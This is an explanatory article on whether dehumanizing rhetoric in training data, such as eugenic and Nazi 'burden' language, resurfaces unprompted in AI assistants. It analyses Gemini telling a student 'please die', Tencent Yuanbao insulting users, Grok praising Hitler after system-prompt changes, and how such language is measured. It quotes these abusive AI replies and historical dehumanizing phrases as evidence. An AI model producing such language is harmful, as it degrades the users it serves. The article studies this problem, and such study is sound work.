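# Dehumanizing language in pretraining data and its unprompted return in AI assistants

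## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web. Some of that text calls people vermin, parasites or a burden on everyone else. Developers then train the models further to answer helpfully and kindly. The question is whether dehumanizing language can still appear when the user has done nothing to prompt it. For example, a user might ask how three siblings should split the cost of their father's nursing home, and the assistant might call the father a drain the family would do better without.

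The question drew newspaper coverage in November 2024, after Google's Gemini called a student a burden on society during a homework session. Such a message doesn't show where its words came from, and most of the relevant research covers related subjects such as rude language, prejudice and broadly harmful behaviour. The answer therefore depends heavily on exactly what counts as dehumanizing and what counts as unprompted.

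### From web text to assistant

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the basic training procedure. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). The model's vocabulary usually contains 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and at each position in the text the model gives every one of them a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows a little more probable.

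In *The Burden of Feeble-Mindedness*, an address to the Massachusetts Medical Society, Fernald (1912) said that the feeble-minded, the period's term for people with intellectual disabilities, "are a parasitic, predatory class". An untrained model might give "parasitic" a probability of 1 in 50,000 after the words "The feeble-minded are a". If the training text includes Fernald's sentence, the training step raises that probability and lowers those of the alternatives, whether or not the sentence is true or decent. Because the model predicts from the whole preceding passage, it can also learn that such sentences are more likely in a 1912 medical address than in a recipe, and that a museum page quoting one will probably go on to condemn it.

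Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The models that Chang and Bergen surveyed were pretrained on roughly 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and later corpora have grown well past that. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a pamphlet or a condolence letter, it writes more of that document.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example dialogues that people have written or approved. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward for a reply is a prediction of how much people would like it. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful replies.

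Both stages adjust the probabilities of tokens, and an assistant usually picks its tokens partly at random according to those probabilities. Training can make a cruel sentence extremely unlikely without making it impossible. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a conversation would still appear about a thousand times in a billion conversations, so the same system can produce a shocking message and still pass a test of a few thousand prompts.

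### People as animals, people as objects

Dehumanizing language presents people as less than human or as lacking human worth, for example as vermin, disease, objects or waste. The most useful account of it comes from social psychology. Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) identifies two things that "human" can mean to someone who denies it to others.

Haslam distinguishes two kinds of dehumanization by the human traits they deny. Animalistic dehumanization denies people the traits that separate humans from animals: refinement, self-control, moral sense and higher reasoning. It likens people to beasts, usually with disgust and contempt, as in "They breed like rats." Mechanistic dehumanization denies people whatever seems basic to human nature, including traits that animals may share, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. It likens people to things or machines and goes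 with indifference. It can occur without harsh words, as when a manager writes "we can swap out those units by Friday" about nurses.

Haslam based the split between the two forms of dehumanization partly on three studies in which participants rated personality traits for how far each was unique to humans and how far each was part of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The two forms can still occur together, since a speaker can find someone both disgusting and interchangeable.

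Haslam's theory is about how people perceive each other, but we can read a language model's output without settling what the model perceives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) reports the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's distinction between cognitive dehumanization, which is thinking of someone as less than human, and rhetorical dehumanization, which is depicting someone that way. Only the rhetorical kind applies to text.

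That weakens one well-known objection. Several critics, among them the philosopher Kate Manne, argue that people who use vermin talk generally know their victims are human. Persecutors humiliate and punish their victims, which would make no sense with rats. On this view, the talk is a metaphor for "disgusting" or "dangerous". If so, it is weak evidence about a speaker's beliefs, but a model can still learn to reproduce it.

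The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a complaint in the same encyclopedia entry that is harder to dismiss. He argues that psychologists have stretched the word to cover almost any case of thinking badly of others. This broad usage affects how text gets labeled. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) counts "negative evaluation of a target group" as sufficient by itself, alongside animal metaphors, objectification, moral disgust and denial of agency. Of the 55 samples that both annotators marked as dehumanizing, 29% were in the negative-evaluation category. A sentence professing hatred of a religious group would count as dehumanizing under the dataset's criteria but not under the narrower definition used above, because it treats the group's members as entirely human.

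### Burden framing

Some of the most damaging language about human worth doesn't compare people to animals or machines. Burden framing describes people as a cost or drain that others would be better off without. The term applies only when the person is treated as the cost and their absence as a benefit. It doesn't cover "Dementia care costs families a great deal," which is a statement about money, or doctors' references to the burden of a disease, which don't devalue anyone who has it.

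American eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, wrote this way in respectable places. Fernald called people with intellectual disabilities one of the "great social and economic burdens of modern times" and recommended segregating them, arguing that no investment in canals, railroads or factories could be as profitable. *Anchors on the Ship of Progress and Weeds in the Human Garden* (O'Brien, 2011) collects metaphors from professional books and journals: anchors, brakes, weeds, refuse, by-products. O'Brien stresses that these did not come from a fringe. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the sterilization of Carrie Buck, a Virginia woman. Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion describes people who "sap the strength of the State" (DNA Learning Center, *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (2)*).

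In Germany, the jurist Binding and the psychiatrist Hoche extended this reasoning to justify killing. Their *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920) described lives with "negative value" whose end would free the state from a burden. It reads like a legal memorandum, full of pity and qualifications, and it rules out killing anyone who still has a will to live. According to T4-Denkmal's *The debate about the »annihilation of life unworthy of life«*, advocates justified such killing mainly on economic grounds, and a term then in use for the intended victims was *Ballastexistenzen*, or dead-weight existences.

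The Nazi state turned the argument into mass propaganda. After the sterilization law of July 1933, it regularly called disabled people "useless eaters", as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of the Disabled* records. The propaganda relied heavily on cost figures. The caption on the museum's *Poster promoting the Nazi monthly publication Neues Volk* puts the lifetime cost of one hereditarily ill man at 60,000 Reichsmarks and tells readers that this is their own money. A magazine article in the German Propaganda Archive compares a yearly cost of 1.2 billion marks for "the genetically ill" with 713 million for the whole administration of government.

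Killing began in 1939. The forms that the planners sent to institutions especially emphasized each patient's capacity to work. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* gives the programme's own count of 70,273 people gassed between January 1940 and August 1941. Historians estimate about 250,000 deaths across all phases.

Burden framing can involve both of Haslam's forms of dehumanization. Treating people as entries in a ledger is mechanistic, because it regards them with indifference and reduces them to sums. The word "parasite", which often accompanies this framing, is animalistic. Burden framing deserves its own name because it can occur without either form and sound reasonable.

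### Insult, hate speech and toxicity

Much of the relevant research measures toxicity, the broad category of rude, hateful or threatening text that common automatic classifiers score. Toxicity overlaps with dehumanizing language, and invented examples show where the two differ.

| Kind of language | Example | What places it there |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "You're an idiot." | Attacks one person's ability, not that person's humanity |
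| Hate speech | "Catholics should be driven out of this town." | Hostile to a group for being that group |
| Toxicity, neither of the above | "Shut up or I'll break your arm." | Threatening, but not about a group or anyone's worth |
| Dehumanizing, animalistic | "Those migrants are an infestation." | People as vermin |
| Dehumanizing, mechanistic | "Residents over ninety are expired stock." | People as objects |
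| Burden framing | "Your sister would be better off without the expense of you." | A person as a cost to remove |

The infestation sentence is also hate speech, and any competent classifier would score it as toxic. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) argue in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* that dehumanizing language typically underlies hate speech and abuse. But they also found dehumanizing associations in thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, which is not a toxic source, and the last two rows of the table contain no rude words. A toxicity score therefore can't show whether a text contains dehumanizing language.

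Single words don't determine whether a sentence is dehumanizing either. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of subhuman references, does not count "Rats spread disease" as one because the sentence is about rats. Engelmann and colleagues also exclude accounts of someone else's dehumanization, such as a historian explaining the phrase "useless eaters" without applying it to anyone.

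### What counts as unprompted

A dehumanizing reply is unprompted when nothing in the user's messages or the operator's instructions asked for it, cast it as role-play or provoked it. (The operator is the business that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions.) The definition is strict, and it rules out most of the alarming examples in circulation:

- **Requests.** *HarmProfile* (2026) prints a reply in which Kimi-2.6, a Chinese model, drafts a museum policy for embalming living Indigenous elders as specimens. The user had asked for exactly that.
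- **Role-play.** A user who wants a speech by a fictional camp commandant has invited the commandant's vocabulary.
- **Operator instructions.** A business can tell its assistant to be cruel, or to play a character who is.
- **Earlier hostile text.** This includes the user's own insults, a pasted article and a web page that the assistant has fetched, since a model continues in the vein of what precedes.

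The last exclusion produces awkward cases. If a user in distress writes "I'm just a burden to everyone," a reply that agrees would be appalling, and perhaps more dangerous than any other example here, but it would not count as unprompted because the user introduced the framing. Burden framing would count as unprompted in an answer to a user who asks only what home care costs.

The definition also depends only on the conversation, not on how the model was trained. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on bad examples and then ask it harmless questions. Any vicious answers it gives are unprompted under this definition, but that doesn't settle how much they reveal about models that weren't fine-tuned this way.

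### Four claims in one question

The worry about old rhetoric coming back combines four claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. The rhetoric is in the training corpus.
2. The model learns it.
3. Safety training leaves it in place.
4. It surfaces without a request.

The first claim does not establish the second. Binding and Hoche's tract *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* is free to read on Project Gutenberg, but that doesn't show that any particular model trained on it. Developers may filter out such documents. Where they don't, one pamphlet among trillions of tokens may leave little trace, since developers avoid repeating examples in pretraining when they can. What a model learns from a document also depends on the text around it. The English extract of the tract appears beneath a note about the opposition the tract provoked and its influence on the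 Nazi killing programme. A model that trains on that page could learn to recognize the rhetoric and connect it with condemnation without learning to use it.

A model that learns dehumanizing rhetoric in pretraining may not keep it. Chang and Bergen cite studies in which models lost some of what they had learned about grammar and meaning during later fine-tuning, so later training could in principle erase the rhetoric. Safety training might instead suppress it only in the kinds of conversation that training covered. The two outcomes look identical in those conversations, so telling them apart requires testing the model in other kinds.

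The examples in *HarmProfile* bear on the third claim but not the fourth. They show that some released models could still write dehumanizing text in 2026 when a user asked for it. A model with that ability may never use it when answering an ordinary question, such as one about nursing-home fees.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If an assistant called someone a burden unprompted, the cause might be a flaw in the post-training data, or a general shift toward hostility that happened to produce those words. No museum ever wrote a document like the museum policy, and the reply describes its own exhibit as a "colonial cabinet of wonders", as a critic of colonial museums would. The model seems to have built its dehumanizing text partly from writing against dehumanization. So even a confirmed case of the fourth claim would not prove its link to the first. Proving that would require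 changing the training data and seeing the output change with it, or tracing the words back to their source documents.

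## Reported cases of unprovoked hostile replies

Gemini's reply of 13 November 2024 is the clearest public example of an assistant aiming dehumanizing language at a user who hadn't asked for it. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was doing homework with the chatbot while his sister sat beside him. His opening question, given in Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, was about the difficulties older adults have in earning an income after retirement. According to Morales, in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, the reply came after about twenty prompts on the welfare of older people, including elder abuse.

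The student's last message contained nothing hostile. In the shared conversation, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* links to, the student pasted a true-or-false statement about the nearly 10 million American children who live in households headed by a grandparent. The message also included stray text from the test page: the answer options for question 15, the number and point value of question 16, the word "Listen", and a second statement, that people's social networks grow as they begin to age.

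Gemini's reply began, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It told the student that he was not special, important or needed. It called him "a waste of time and resources", "a burden on society", "a drain on the earth", "a blight on the landscape" and "a stain on the universe". It ended, "Please die. Please."

This is burden framing, because it treats a person as a burden on others and his death as a relief to them. "Blight" and "stain" also dehumanize him in the narrower sense, by likening him to a plant disease and to dirt. The student told CBS News, in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that he did nothing to incite the reply, and the visible conversation supports his account. Elder abuse is a grim subject, but a homework question about it is not hostile and doesn't invite abuse.

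Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. The reply made no sense as an answer to the question, but it was coherent in itself. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reproduces a separate statement on X, in which Google said the problem appeared isolated to this conversation and that it was disabling further sharing and continuation of the chat while it investigated. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* gives Google's fullest position, which was that an investigation had found no systemic problem but the company could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

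None of these statements gives a cause, and Google does not appear to have published one in the two years since. CBS News asked whether someone could manipulate Gemini into such a reply and got no answer. It is very unlikely that the student faked the message, since Google treated it as Gemini's own output and the conversation was available at a link on Google's site. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the story credible on 19 November, according to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact checks.

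### Claims that it happened again

Two days after the original reply, people on X were experimenting with the shared conversation. The marketing news site PPC Land collected their posts. In one screenshot, a user answered Gemini's message with "But I don't want to", and a draft reply included the words "it would be best for everyone if you did". Another user wrote that the hostile replies came "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" (a space typed at the end of the message), and that they stopped after a short wait or on a different account.

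PPC Land describes this as independent verification by multiple users, but its evidence is a few posts from a handful of accounts. Nobody reported the number of attempts. The article also contradicts itself, describing all three drafts as harmful in one passage and saying in another that the third offered crisis resources.

Even if the "But I don't want to" screenshot is genuine, it doesn't show a second unprompted reply, because the conversation already contained the hostile first one. The trailing-space claim would matter more. A space at the end of a message is invisible to a reader but can change the tokens the model receives. If hostile replies came "pretty often" after the student's own last message with one space added, then something in that conversation had made hostility likely, and the original reply was not a one-in-a-million accident. But the article doesn't make clear which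 message had the extra space, so the claim is weak evidence.

### Rival explanations of the Gemini reply

Gemini may have learned to associate old people with being a burden, which is the explanation closest to the worry about old rhetoric. Twenty questions about ageing, income and care would make text on the cost of old people more probable, and some of that text is contemptuous. This accounts for "burden on society" and "waste of time and resources", but it doesn't explain well why the reply attacked the person typing, who was 29. If the association were strong, milder descriptions of old people as a burden should also appear in ordinary answers about pensions or care homes. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Gemini had answered the earlier questions without incident.

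Other readers thought the reply came from science fiction. To them, the exchange resembled a story in which a user makes one tedious demand after another until the machine lashes out and addresses him as "human." Post-training teaches an assistant that it is an AI, and novels and films contain many lines spoken by AIs. In *The Matrix* (1999), a computer program tells a captive man that human beings are a disease. This explanation also traces dehumanizing language to pretraining, but to screenplays and fan fiction instead of eugenics or propaganda. Later experiments found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, which makes the general idea of a dormant hostile character more credible, though those experiments were not on Gemini.

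A commenter under Morales's article suggested a more mundane explanation, that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse of an elderly person and left out the quotation marks and the introduction. This fits the content well, since "you are not needed" is the kind of thing an abuser says to a dependent parent. But the user's last message didn't ask for an example, and an abusive relative would be unlikely to call a parent "human". Niusha Shafiabady, a computing academic, gave Information Age a looser version of this explanation, in which Gemini failed to answer the question and produced text on the conversation's negative theme.

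In *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User, Calling Them "Stain on the Universe"*, Al-Sibai reports theories that the student had caused the reply by building a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, or by inserting an instruction and then hiding it. The word "Listen", which some people took as a trace of a spoken command, is more likely the label of an audio button that he copied along with the rest of the test page. Google didn't blame him when Al-Sibai's outlet, Futurism, asked, and it was in a better position than anyone to check what its servers had received. Its remark to Fox Business still leaves open the possibility of a hidden instruction, which would mean the reply was not unprompted.

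The remaining explanation is a fault in sampling or serving. Because sampling is partly random, Gemini could have drawn a very unlikely opening, such as "This is for you, human", after which abuse was a likely continuation. A fault in the software that runs the model fits the reply less well, because corrupted computation would probably produce gibberish, and a mix-up between users would produce an answer to someone else's question. Bad luck in sampling also explains only the timing, so one of the other explanations must account for why the hostile reply had any probability at all.

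Rerunning the conversation with small changes would separate most of these explanations:

| Explanation | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|
| Rhetoric about old people as burdens | The burden wording disappears when the questions concern, say, soil chemistry |
| Science-fiction script | Hostility survives a change of subject but not a shorter, friendlier conversation |
| Sample of verbal abuse | Hostility disappears when the questions about abuse are gone and the rest stay |
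| Hidden user instruction | The visible text alone never produces the reply |
| Sampling accident | The exact conversation produces it only once in a very large number of runs |
| Serving fault | The reply never returns on working software, and other users had strange replies at the same time |

These tests require the same version of Gemini with the same settings and operator instructions. Google had all of these but published no such results. The most likely explanation, which is a guess based only on the wording of one reply, is that several causes combined. The subject of dependent old people may have led to "burden" and "not needed", fiction about machines may have led to "human" and "universe", and the garbled last message may have given the model no clear question to answer.

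### Yuanbao's insults

*It's HAL out there*, which The Star reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*, describes a complaint about Tencent's Yuanbao, an assistant that tens of millions of people use each day. On 2 January 2026, a user called Jianghan wrote on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted him twice within two hours when he asked it to debug and change some code. It told him to "get lost", dismissed a request as "dumb" and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" He posted screenshots and a screen recording.

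*Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) gives the harshest line in English as "you simply waste other people's time every day". TechNode adds the word "jerk" and reports that multiple users shared such material, while the other accounts describe one man.

Tencent apologized in the comments under the post. It said that its logs showed the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the reply, and that no employee had written it, contrary to what some people online had suspected. The company called the reply a "low-probability anomaly." This is better evidence that the reply was unprompted than anything Google offered, because Tencent checked its records and cleared the user. But Tencent didn't release the logs, and calling the reply an anomaly doesn't explain what caused it. The original post was gone by Monday.

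Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a Chinese New Year greeting image and requested changes about five times. On the last attempt, Yuanbao replaced the wish for a smooth career with a vulgar insult about the recipient's mother. Tencent blamed abnormal output in the processing of conversations with several exchanges and said it had corrected the problem. This narrows down where the failure occurred but does not explain why it produced an obscenity.

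Most of these words are insults that don't present anyone as an animal, a disease or an object. "Dumb" and "jerk" attack a request or a person's character, and the obscenity about someone's mother is degrading but not dehumanizing in this sense. The line about wasting other people's time comes closest to burden framing because it describes the user as a drain on everyone around him, but it doesn't say that others would be better off if he didn't exist. "Get lost" is a demand that he leave the conversation, which is milder than the "please die" sent to the Gemini user.

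An industry analyst whom Li mentions speculated that Yuanbao had learned to be rude from offensive remarks in programmers' notes. The only evidence for this is that the January replies sound like a tired programmer answering a beginner, and the explanation doesn't obviously extend to a New Year's card.

Both Yuanbao episodes and the Gemini one came after a run of requests, but these cases can't show that long, repetitive sessions bring out hostility by leading the model to imitate people in the training text who lose patience. A long conversation contains more replies, so it has more chances to go wrong. People also usually stop and take a screenshot after a chatbot abuses them, so the abuse will tend to come last whatever caused it.

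### Grok and the operator's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it in posts on X. On 8 July 2025, it began praising Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces the worst exchange to a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood "future fascists". Grok commented on Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, then described camps as effective because "no half-measures let the venom spread". This was hate speech, and the reference to venom comes close to dehumanizing language.

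Unlike Google and Tencent, xAI published a cause, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update added obsolete instructions to Grok's usual ones, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran ablations, removing instructions piece by piece to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

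Grok's output was not strictly unprompted, because the operator's instructions had changed its behavior, the threads often already contained hostile text, and some users asked leading questions.

But the three lines don't mention Jews, Hitler or camps. They explain why Grok's restraint failed, not where it had learned what to say. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. The two accounts are compatible, because Grok learned the material in training and the instructions allowed it to use that material.

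On that reading, the Grok case is poor evidence that dehumanizing language appears without a request, but fair evidence that a released model can still produce it with little prompting. The evidence for the second claim is no stronger because the posts Grok was answering supplied some of the vocabulary, and because The Decoder found little public information about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Nobody outside xAI can say how much safety training Grok had received before it produced this language.

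In an earlier Grok episode, outsiders could easily have mistaken prompted replies for unprompted ones. In May 2025, Czopek reports, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject the users hadn't raised. xAI then said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Readers of the public threads couldn't see that instruction.

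In the Gemini and Yuanbao cases, the public also saw the users' messages but not the companies' instructions to their models. In its statements, Tencent said that neither the user nor its staff was responsible, but it didn't address its system prompt. Google didn't mention a system prompt in its statements either. Nothing suggests that either company's instructions caused the replies, but calling them unprompted requires some trust in the companies.

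### Incident records

Several public databases collect such cases, but their entries are less informative than they look. The AI Incident Database has two press reports for the Gemini case and one, in *Incident 1382*, for the first Yuanbao case. Software assigned both cases to the same category, exposure to toxic content, so anyone counting incidents in that category would count "get lost" and "please die" as the same kind of event. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's automated incident monitor, gives "model anomaly" as the direct cause of the harm, but this was Tencent's label for an output it hadn't explained.

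Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 incidents for *RealHarm* and kept 68 harmful conversations for which they had credible evidence and all or much of the text. They attributed 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. If those shares hold more widely, deliberate provocation explains only a minority of publicized failures. But the most common problem was false information rather than hostility, and the category of model flaws would include both contempt for old people learned in training and imperfectly reproduced lines from a film script.

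In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from 2016 to September 2026, compared them with US securities filings, and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Incident databases mostly contain what a user chose to post and a journalist chose to cover, so they are far more likely to include a message telling a student to die than a quiet remark that someone's grandmother is a drain on her family.

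The rate of abusive replies can't be calculated from reported cases. Suppose an assistant sends 100 million replies a day and one in ten million is abusive. That makes about 300 abusive replies a month, but the public might hear of only one, just as it might if only one had been sent. Estimating how often such replies occur requires sampling large numbers of replies from the model and using methods that can estimate the frequency of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

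In these cases, widely used assistants sent hostile replies to people who, on all the available evidence, had done nothing to provoke them, and at least one reply was dehumanizing. The cases can't show which training data the words came from. Gemini could have picked up "a burden on society" from a eugenicist's lecture, a leaflet on recognizing elder abuse, a teenager's post about feeling worthless or a museum page that condemns the phrase. Identifying the source would take data attribution, which requires access to the model and its training documents. Outsiders don't have that access for Gemini.

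## How dehumanizing language is measured

Training corpora and large sets of chatbot replies are too big for people to read, so finding dehumanizing language in them requires software. Researchers developed most existing tools for newspapers and social media, where people write about groups in the third person. These tools are much less suited to a message like Gemini's, which attacked one person, addressed as "you".

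### The four-element framework

In 2020, Mendelsohn and colleagues published the first known computational study of dehumanization. They drew on social psychology to identify four elements of dehumanization that can be detected in word choice: negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency, moral disgust and vermin metaphors. They measured all four in *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015, using the word "American" for comparison.

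Several of the measures depend on word vectors. A program called word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, its vector, by learning to predict which other words appear within ten words of it. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the vectors for "rats" and "cockroaches" should be similar. The researchers trained separate vectors for each year so they could track how the newspaper's use of a word changed.

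One study measured negative evaluation in three ways. The simplest averaged the pleasantness of the words in a paragraph, using a lexicon that rates 20,000 words from 0 to 1 ("nightmare" is near the bottom and "love" near the top). A paragraph about something terrible happening to someone can score low even if the writer sympathizes with the victim, so the second measure used verbs. For "A violently attacked B", a lexicon of 900 verbs puts the writer's attitude at −0.6 toward A and +0.23 toward B. The third measure averaged the pleasantness of the 500 words whose vectors are closest to that of the group's name.

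Denial of agency means treating people as unable to control their own actions. The researchers calculated how often the group was the subject of an active verb, such as "search" rather than "wait". They also averaged the "dominance" ratings of the 500 closest words, on a scale that runs from words like "powerful" down to "frail" and "penniless". Dominance means power over others, so it is only a rough substitute for control over oneself.

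To measure moral disgust, the researchers took a dictionary of more than thirty words and word stems, including "sin" and "pervert", and averaged their vectors into a single vector for disgust. They then measured how close the vector for the group's name was to it. They didn't count the words because such words are rare in a newspaper, so counts would reveal little.

### The vermin measure step by step

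The vermin measure uses the same method, and a small version can be done by hand.

1. Take the vectors for "vermin", "rodent(s)", "rat(s)", "mice", "cockroaches", "termite(s)", "bedbug(s)" and "fleas". The researchers left out "mouse" and "flea" because the newspaper used them more often in other senses, and word2vec gives a word only one vector however many meanings it has.
2. Average these vectors, giving more weight to more frequent words. Call the result *v*.
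3. Average the forms of the group's name in the same way, for example "gay" and "gays". Call the result *g*.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(g, v) = \frac{g \cdot v}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numbers in this example are invented, and real vectors have a hundred or more numbers instead of two. Suppose "rats" has the vector (4, 0) and appears 300 times, while "fleas" has the vector (4, 4) and appears 100 times. The weighted average is (300 × (4, 0) + 100 × (4, 4)) / 400, which is (4, 1). Two invented groups then compare as follows:

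| Group name | Dot product with (4, 1) | Product of the lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, (3, 2) | 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14 | √13 × √17 ≈ 14.87 | 0.94 |
| Group B, (1, 4) | 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 | √17 × √17 = 17 | 0.47 |

Group A's name can be much closer to vermin even if the newspaper never called its members rats, because the name only has to appear among words that surround "rats", such as "infest" or "scurry". The method can pick up hints that a word search would miss. But a series of articles about tenants in rat-infested buildings could also move the word "tenants" toward vermin, even if every article was written in support of the tenants.

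### Three decades of the *New York Times*

Over the thirty years, the names for LGBTQ people, taken together, moved away from vermin and disgust, and the paragraphs containing them became more positive. But "homosexual" was closer to vermin than "gay" was, and it did not move significantly away. By 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "infanticide". By then the newspaper had restricted "homosexual" mainly to sexual activity, clinical contexts and other people's words, so part of the difference may come from the subjects writers still used it for.

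The results for agency were inconsistent. The dominance ratings of words near the LGBTQ names rose over time, but the verb measure fell slightly.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also checked the vector measures against human judgment. For each measure, online workers rated 120 paragraphs with the highest or lowest scores. Their ratings supported the measures of negative evaluation, disgust and vermin, but their ratings of agency did not differ significantly between the paragraphs with the highest and lowest dominance scores.

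In the same test, the gap between the two ends of the score range was largest when workers judged the views of people mentioned in an article and smallest when they judged the author's own. This showed that the scores were picking up the contempt of the people mentioned more than the author's. Only three paragraphs in the collection explicitly mentioned vermin, and all three criticized comparing people to them. In 1999, "gay" was close to unusually negative words because the newspaper was covering the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student.

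These scores therefore describe a word's associations in a body of text, not how often writers dehumanize people in their own voice. A high vermin score could come from a corpus full of propaganda or from one full of articles condemning it. Associations are still worth measuring in a training corpus, because a language model also learns from which words appear together.

### Scoring metaphors in single posts

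Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, scored individual tweets about immigration, which a method that needs a year of newspapers can't do. They looked for seven kinds of metaphor: animals, vermin, parasites, water, war, commodities and physical pressure. Physical pressure covers descriptions of immigrants as a weight on a country or as a force that makes it burst.

Each score is the sum of two numbers. For the first, a language model lists the metaphorical words in a tweet and assigns each to a category. The program divides the number of words in each category by the natural logarithm of one plus the tweet's word count, so one water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1/ln 7, or 0.51. For the second, a smaller model turns the whole tweet into a vector, and the program calculates its cosine similarity with the average vector of sample sentences such as "They flood in." The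 second number can detect a metaphor even if no single word makes it obvious, and the tweet doesn't have to name a group.

To test the method, 617 people labeled 1,600 tweets, with about eight judgments per tweet. They often disagreed, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two researchers in a pilot test reached 0.67. Mendelsohn and Budak then counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of its annotators labeled it that way. The version they used for their main analysis, with GPT-4o as the language model, ranked a random metaphorical tweet above a random non-metaphorical one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

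That version did best on water, at 89%, and worst on physical pressure, at 65%. The low score on physical pressure matters for detecting burden framing, because "They are a burden" is one of that category's sample sentences. The category is also much broader than burden framing. Its high-scoring examples include the headline "Migrant Caravan Collapses After Pressure From Trump" and a warning that separating children from their parents could overwhelm "an already strained system", neither of which presents anyone as a burden that others would be better off without.

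The main analysis covered 400,000 US tweets from 2018 and 2019. Conservative authors scored higher on all seven metaphors, but only by 0.008 to 0.017 after adjusting for factors such as tweet length and follower count, while the most metaphorical tweets scored around 1. Metaphors involving animals, vermin and parasites were associated with more retweets, especially for liberal authors. Strongly liberal authors also used these metaphors more than moderate liberals.

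The liberal tweets help explain this. Some repeated the president's word "infestation" to condemn it, and others objected that officials were caging migrants "like animals". A few used such metaphors against their opponents, including one that compared Melania Trump to a tick. By design, the method doesn't separate these uses, since annotators were instructed to judge the language and not the author's stance.

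### Extending the framework to hostile and sexual text

*A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues including Haslam, 2026) applied the framework to 10.3 million posts from an incel forum. Incels, or "involuntary celibates", are part of the "manosphere", a group of online communities known for hostility to women. The team replaced the vermin vector with one for animals in general and added a measure of mind denial, based on how far a group's name is from words for thoughts and feelings.

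Names for women scored only slightly worse than names for men overall, and no single element showed a reliable difference. Baes and colleagues conclude that the forum dehumanizes both sexes. Similar scores could also mean that the measures miss much of the forum's contempt for women. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture insulting coinages such as "femoid", used in place of "woman". These words are themselves dehumanizing, but the method uses them to locate posts about women.

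The researchers also had BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, complete "Women deserve to be ...". Its top answer was "happy", and "raped" was tenth, with a probability of about 1%. After further training on the forum's 2024 posts, the probability of "raped" rose to 56%. A model can clearly learn a community's contempt from its writing, but training only on that community's posts is very different from including them among trillions of other words.

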